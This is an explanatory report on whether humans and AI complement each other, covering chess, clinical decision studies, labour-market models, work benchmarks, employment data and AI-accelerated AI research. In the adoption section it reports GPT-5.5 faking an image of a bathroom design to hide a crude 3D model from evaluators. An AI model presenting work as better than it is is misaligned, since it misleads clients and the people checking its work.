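Human help lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn, which led to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. He writes that engines built on neural networks then removed most such opportunities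 within about two years. His main remaining hope was to manoeuvre for dozens of moves in positions with locked pawns.

Edwards won his own title with two wins and 14 draws, which shows how little room remained for a player to gain an edge. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one opponent lost through an apparent clerical error and another seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the 120 games that Edwards didn't play ended in an ordinary win. By November 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

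Draws on this scale don't prove that people contribute nothing, since a player who avoids a rare engine mistake gets the same half point as one who copies every move. But if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can add much. Software can also choose between engines, which used to be a person's job. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that switches between up to ten chess systems with different strategies and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

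A weaker partner could still help in principle. Shoresh combined a program that imitates human players with a much less humanlike engine and found considerable potential for synergy. To realise that potential, something has to recognise when the humanlike program has the better move, but that doesn't have to be a person.

### Doctors with AI advice

Medicine is a harder test than chess because patients differ and the right answer may stay unknown for months. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 helped the doctors little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But written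 cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

Doctors can misuse advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts of both from seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below use those counts to show the share of cases in which clinicians kept a wrong answer although the AI was right, and the share in which they gave up a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one.

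| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Both | Kept a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: colitis severity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
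| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

Synergy appeared only in the three studies where clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The large gain for spinal X-rays comes from the smallest study, with 288 judgements.

Suppose the AI is more accurate than the human, and the pair always keeps an answer they both gave. Campagner and colleagues prove that the pair then beats the AI only if the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the knee study, radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). In the four studies without synergy, clinicians trusted the AI too little far more often than they trusted it too much. When the AI contradicted them, they gave up at most 15% of their right answers but kept at least 59% of their wrong ones. This pattern suggests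 a different explanation for the lack of synergy than the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

This may not apply to every clinic. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, and people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. When a system is nearly always right, the danger may instead be that people rely on it too much. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after a long run of accurate outputs.

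In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI predictions didn't consistently improve professional radiologists' diagnoses, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

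A Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women divided the work differently. The AI rated the risk in each mammogram, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. In results published in 2025, this method found 29% more cancers than standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and it required 44% less reading. The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve a real medical service, but it isn't evidence of synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone.

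### Complementarity as a stage

A person who improves on an AI's work can start to make it worse as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor raises the accuracy to about 88%. If the AI improves to 98%, the same doctor lowers it to about 97%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overturn. The doctor stops helping once the AI is right about 96% of the time. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice.

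On this reasoning, synergy lasts only as long as people can recognise enough of the AI's errors. The writer Gwern Branwen drew a stronger conclusion from chess, which *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises as the claim that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. A reader objected that chess, with its limited options and no hidden information, is a poor guide to the rest of human activity. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have used it to promote partnership. That is a fair reply to the optimists, but it doesn't support the ten-year limit. A doctor can ask a patient another question or notice something missing from the record, and this can keep the doctor and AI together ahead of the AI alone for as long as the AI lacks that information. The advantage will be harder to keep where the AI can ask the questions too.

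### Roles that don't depend on accuracy

People may also have a role that doesn't require them to be better at the task. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess has become more popular since machines surpassed people. Spectators want to see what a person can do. But human tournaments forbid players to consult engines, while correspondence chess allows them and has trouble producing a winner. Sports can protect the human role by banning machines, but if a hospital banned a more accurate diagnostic system, more of its patients would be misdiagnosed.

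Trust is a more practical reason to involve people. *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?* (Jiang, 2025) combined 170 studies of how consumers respond to human and AI service, with 63,376 participants. AI did better on objective, practical tasks, and people did better where warmth, empathy or a customer's identity mattered. This supports a lasting human role in some services, but customers' preferences may change as they get used to AI.

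Responsibility is a weaker reason for keeping a person involved than it seems. A court or a patient may want a person to answer for a decision, however accurate the AI is. Vaccaro and her colleagues add that a person could be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. To do that, the person must be able to recognise those errors. Someone who signs off on recommendations they can't judge doesn't make the decisions safer, even if they take the blame. Jiang found that collaboration helps less when it is unclear who is accountable.

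Setting goals is the human role that depends least on outperforming AI. An AI might predict better than any doctor how long a patient would live with and without an operation, but the patient would still have to decide how much pain an extra year is worth. *Leave it to the Machines?*, a philosophical essay from Cardiff University, argues that more capable AI makes it more important to know how to delegate in a way that fits a good human life. People can keep this role even after they lose any advantage in accuracy, but it may make up only a few minutes of the work a doctor does now.

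## Replacement and complement in paid work

If AI takes over most of what a doctor does, the remaining work could become more valuable, or it could stop justifying a doctor's salary. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as taking notes, reading a scan or explaining a treatment. Employers give each task to whatever does it best for the money. In an example from *Tasks at Work* (2026), craft workers, unskilled workers, people with computerised equipment or robots could assemble smartphones. A factory that switches to robots still needs someone to check quality, manage stock and sell the phones, and it may need more of these people if cheaper phones sell better.

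### How automation changes the remaining tasks

Suppose a translator spends half her time writing first drafts and half revising them. If AI produces the drafts for almost nothing, she can finish twice as many pages a day. The effect on translators as a group depends on how many more pages customers order. If the price per page halves and customers order three times as many pages, the total hours of human work rise by half. If they order only one and a half times as many, the hours fall by a quarter. The AI and the tasks are the same in both cases, so a list of what AI can do doesn't show whether it will complement translators or replace them.

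When machines have taken over a task, the workers who did it have usually been able to move to other work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will continue. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do their next jobs, whereas an AI with general abilities might be able to.

The O-ring model explains why a task that people keep can gain value. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The newsletter The Scaffold recounts how the economist Michael Kremer turned the accident into a theory of production seven years later. In his model, a product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together. Ten tasks done at a quality of 0.99 give 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If one task drops to 0.80 and the other nine stay the same, the result is about 0.73.

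Suppose a person does one of the ten tasks and can raise its quality from 0.80 to 0.90 by taking more care. If the other nine tasks are also at 0.80, the extra care adds only 0.013 to the quality of the product. If machines have raised the other nine to 0.99, it adds 0.091, nearly seven times as much. Her care is worth more, even though her skill is the same, because low quality in the other tasks no longer cancels most of its effect.

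Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend more time on the others and do them better. They show that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They also argue that exposure indices, which rate an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, overstate job losses if tasks depend on one another in this way.

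In the model, an employer who replaces a worker with a machine on one task, lowering the quality of that task from 0.99 to 0.90, loses 9% of the value of the whole product, and so has reason to wait. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything. Machines could therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on employment, and firms could then automate a large part of a job all at once.

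There is some evidence that employers pay more for the tasks that remain after automation. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements and found that after firms automated some of their work, they asked for more detailed skills and offered 8.7% more pay. This was true of both routine and non-routine jobs, with or without a college requirement. However, the advertisements don't show how many workers the firms no longer needed, and the study predates today's language models.

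### Comparative advantage and its limit

Some economists argue that people would keep working even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can produce ten engineering designs or 100 letters, while a person can produce a tenth of a design or 20 letters. The AI gives up a tenth of a design for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only one two-hundredth. Total output is therefore higher if the AI designs and the person writes letters, even though the AI writes five times as fast. This is comparative advantage, which economists normally use to explain why a rich country trades with a poor one. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version in which people are like ants to an AGI, which still trades with them because it can't do everything at once.

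Under comparative advantage, people would have something useful to do, but it might not pay enough to live on. The AI in the example needs 12 minutes to write the 20 letters that take a person an hour. If an hour of its computing costs $10, it can do the person's hour of work for $2. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour to write letters, so competition pushes the wage towards that level. If computing were so scarce that an hour of it cost $500, the same person could earn up to $100 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while computing stays expensive, and companies are rapidly building data centres, which add to the supply of computing.

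### Wages if AI can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case, assuming that AGI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, unless it becomes extremely expensive. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance, doesn't have to expand. He proves that AI eventually can do all the bottleneck work and does so, though people may still do some of it. If AI did only some bottleneck tasks, its output would keep growing while output from the tasks left to people stayed fixed, and the economy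 would gain by moving computing to those tasks. This is why comparative advantage doesn't leave any bottleneck work that only people do.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output eventually follows this formula:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Y is output, Q is the amount of computing and A is the output that one unit of computing yields. H(s) is the amount of human labour with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing needed to match one unit of that labour in the most demanding task it can do. The sum covers every skill. Labour now adds to output just as extra computers would, and its wage is A × CEU(s), the value of the computing it saves.

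For example, suppose one unit of computing can do an hour of a clerk's work, producing $2 of output, and 20 units can do an hour of a surgeon's work. Clerks then earn $2 an hour and surgeons $40. With a million units of computing, 1,000 hours of clerks' work and 100 hours of surgeons' work, output is 2 × (1,000,000 + 1,000 + 2,000), or $2,006,000. Workers receive $6,000 of that, about 0.3%. If computing doubles, output rises to $4,006,000, but workers still receive $6,000. Their share of national income falls towards zero as computing grows.

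The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. If wages for it rose above the cost of the computing that could replace the workers, employers would automate it. Restrepo applies the same reasoning to jobs that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy. He asks whether patients would insist on a person if they could have an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and never tired. In his view, enough computing can make up for any shortfall, though it may cost too much to be practical. Some customers might still prefer a person, and if that preference lasted, his assumption that computing can replace all human work would be wrong.

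The timing of replacement depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If every replacement needed as much computing as a brain, computers could not replace many people yet. But AI may need far less for many jobs, as a calculator does for arithmetic. Total computing could also grow, and Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54.

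He proves that, despite the falling share, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. The proof assumes that skill and computing are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Some workers could also lose heavily even if total wages did not fall.

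Korinek and Suh (2024) get a wider range of results in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. In their model, wages can rise forever if complexity has no limit and enough very complex tasks remain. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall even earlier if automation outpaces the growth of capital, such as machines and buildings, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh are gloomier than Restrepo, probably because workers in their economy depend on capital, which his imaginary zone doesn't need.

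Society could also reserve some jobs for people. lydianottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes Korinek and Suh's suggestion that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, could keep labour scarce and wages rising even if machines could do everything. Complementarity would then depend on law and custom, and people would have to pay more for a human judge than for a machine.

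### Testing AI on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can replace a freelancer on a complete project. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

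The AI gets the same brief and files. For each project, three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed scoring checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects (2.5%). These were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper work. Evaluators rated 46% of the AI work as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent produced eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

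The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from less than a year later. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Some of the improvement may come from a better set-up, in which the agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until they fixed it or reached the spending limit. But freelancers can also use good software and take criticism, so this is a fairer test of what AI could do for a client.

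Trying Fable 5 first could still cost clients more than it saved. The centre allowed it up to $150 of computing per project. A client who tried it on every project and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would avoid the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time, saving about $100 per project at the average price. If each attempt used the full $150, the client would lose about $50 per project, before counting the time spent checking the work. Clients could do better by using AI only for the kinds of project it handles well, and computing may become cheaper.

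Longer projects were no less likely to succeed, unlike the software tasks in METR's results. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Many failures involved work in which an agent has to look or listen to find its mistakes.

AI does far better in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. When GDPval was launched, the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. OpenAI later reported rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

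Both tests compare AI with professionals, but they cover different work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models handle well, whereas much of the Remote Labor Index requires video, sound or three-dimensional models. AI's average performance across all office work would probably fall between its results on the two tests. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. They warn that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too clearly defined and self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client.

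Epoch AI addressed part of this problem by testing models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. Epoch later tested six models, including the successors to those two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none reached the standard Epoch expects of employees. Under the O-ring model, a model that meets two thirds of the criteria may be worth much less than two thirds of an employee, because someone must find and fix the parts that fall short.

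### The employment gap among young workers

US payroll records show no sign of widespread job losses from AI so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6%, and employment in the group with the most such tasks rose by about 4%.

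Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The change came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and base pay hardly changed. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the written-down knowledge people learn at college more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, AI substitutes for junior employees and complements senior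 ones in the same office. This pattern may not last, because firms need junior employees to gain experience and eventually fill senior jobs.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made firms more cautious about hiring. But the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. It also remains when they adjust for remote work or leave out technology firms and computer jobs, so a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom can't be the whole cause.

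Education is harder to rule out. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of schooling, so a weak market for graduates could explain part of it, although AI might be weakening that market. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, especially around the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found less hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK from 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused any decline that began before then.

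The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap is most convincing as a sign of AI's effects where the losses fall on young workers in jobs that people use AI to automate, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that combination.

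### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Employment of radiologists rose instead. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast, to more than 400. According to the magazine Works in Progress, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

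Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was wrong partly because image analysis is only one part of a radiologist's job. Works in Progress cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. If AI cut the time spent on images by 44%, as it did for reading mammograms in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's working day, which a hospital short of radiologists could easily use.

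In slides about his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan notes that radiology is forecast to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability in which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Law and liability are simpler explanations, since hospitals generally need a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Radiology is good evidence that superhuman performance at a profession's best-known task needn't reduce employment within a decade. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could also advise other doctors, as radiologists do, or about jobs such as customer service, where mistakes do little harm and no law requires a person.

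### How quickly organisations adopt AI

Radiology fits the broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, developing products and using those products as separate stages. Narayanan's slides give examples of each stage, ways to measure it and reasons it takes time.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
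|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approach |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much users gain | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

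However capable a model is, a hospital still has to test it on its own patients, retrain its staff and settle who is liable. The slides compare this with the electrification of factories. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came around the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings to give each machine its own motor. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because AI that has already learned from the internet now needs to learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

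Figures on adoption depend on what researchers count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Employees may use chatbots that their firms don't count, and a survey of firms counts a corner shop the same as a bank. Neither figure distinguishes asking one question a week from using AI all day. Narayanan's slides give an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. That estimate dates from before agents were common.

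Narayanan expects AI to affect professions as the internet did, eliminating a few but helping most others. He predicts that AI will be involved in most office work and that people will spend much of their time specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it. He says this would change work as completely as the Industrial Revolution did.

Those who expect faster change, including the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, can reply that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. An agent can connect old software to new, write training material and redesign a procedure. An agent that uses the same email and programs as an employee also requires less reorganisation than a new kind of motor did, and it reaches customers over an internet connection they already have. If established firms are still too slow, new firms can build everything around AI from the start and take the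 established firms' customers.

This is a good reply to limits that are themselves work, such as building products and training staff, but a weaker one to laws and to the time it takes to find out whether a system is reliable. AI can't yet dependably judge AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated evaluator on the Remote Labor Index, the evaluator passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, but anyone who opened the actual 3D model could see that it was crude. A firm that let AI approve AI's work would have accepted many results that clients would reject.

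Programming should be the best case for fast adoption, since programmers took up AI early and can install it in minutes. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase. Releases would rise by 30% if, for example, writing code made up 36% of the work behind each one and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. On the same assumption, releases would rise by only about 56% even if writing code took no time. The figures for activity and releases may not be directly comparable, and downloads may take time to catch up. For releases to keep pace with code, AI would also have to speed up testing, coordination between colleagues and decisions about what to build.

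## AI that speeds up AI research

AI research may be easier to speed up than ordinary software development because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments that produce a number, such as a model's error rate or the cost of training it. An AI that was good only at this work would still be narrow, but it could help build a successor that has a better way of learning and might be good at many other things. So even if the complement view describes today's systems correctly, it could be wrong about future ones.

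Good's 1965 argument began with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. But recursive self-improvement can begin with a machine that is good only at AI research, while people still direct the work. If researchers measure progress with automatic tests, the machine may help them build successors that are far better at tasks these tests can check and only a little better at the rest. Broad ability would also require better ways to train judgement or to learn from little data.

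### When the loop sustains itself

Software efficiency is the amount of ability that developers get from a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research, then when efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research each month. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each doubling takes.

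Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If r is 2, it takes 1.41 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 12 months.

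| r | Work compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | More than 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The loop sustains itself and speeds up only if r is above 1, that is, if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. If r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so a physical limit would have to end the process, though perhaps only after enormous gains.

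The number of computers stays fixed in this example. Real companies keep adding computers and staff, so progress can stay fast even if r is below 1, but only if they keep adding them. The example also leaves out human researchers. While people still do part of the work, doubling AI's efficiency less than doubles the total effort, so the loop is weaker. It gets stronger as people hand over more of the work.

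Experiments are a further constraint, because researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If computing stays fixed, doubling the labour raises the speed by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With an r of 1.5, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last if only labour mattered, but with fixed computing it takes 108% as long, so progress slows. Even with an r of 2, ten doublings take 8.6 years instead of 3.3. Fixed computing limits progress less if better software lets each experiment use less computing, and more if extra labour is a worse substitute for experiments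 than the formula assumes.

Companies can relax the constraint by buying more computers. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. He notes that more revenue means more money for computing. This creates a wider loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for the computers used to develop the next generation. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so this loop can't speed up as abruptly as one that depends on software alone.

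In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of whether the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to do so. AI could still speed up research a lot. If AI assistants make every researcher twice as productive and then stop improving, progress will be faster than before but won't keep accelerating.

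### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could use, which includes scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used to train models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

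METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the scores. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR limits this claim to well-specified tasks. NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

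In a summary given in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing amounts of computing. For one to happen, some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

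Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but would not easily explain why it has lasted a year. She also quotes an Anthropic researcher who said the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the speed-up in October 2026, not the whole year.

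People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast when its employees are 12 times as productive, because they may all be waiting for the same computers.

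Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

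The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, which were awkward for Anthropic because the company was about to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for slower progress.

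### Objections to the twofold figure

Anthropic's models may have improved faster for a reason that won't recur. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually produce a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord thinks the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but his reply offers no new evidence that a sceptic could check.

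METR still got a figure of about two in almost every version of its analysis when it tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks or left out particular models. The acceleration looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other companies instead of with its own past. Anthropic may partly have been catching up, in which case its earlier progress was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

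As described earlier, the index covers only tasks with answers someone can score. If AI helps most with research on such tasks, the index will exaggerate how much faster AI is improving at everything else. But it can also miss progress, because a benchmark can't measure the ability to solve problems harder than its hardest question. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that mathematics scores haven't risen much faster, even though AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

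### Why Anthropic's answer changed

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026, partly in response to criticism. In February it published a risk report with a reassuring conclusion about automated research, but METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support it. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that research could speed up substantially before AI had automated all of it.

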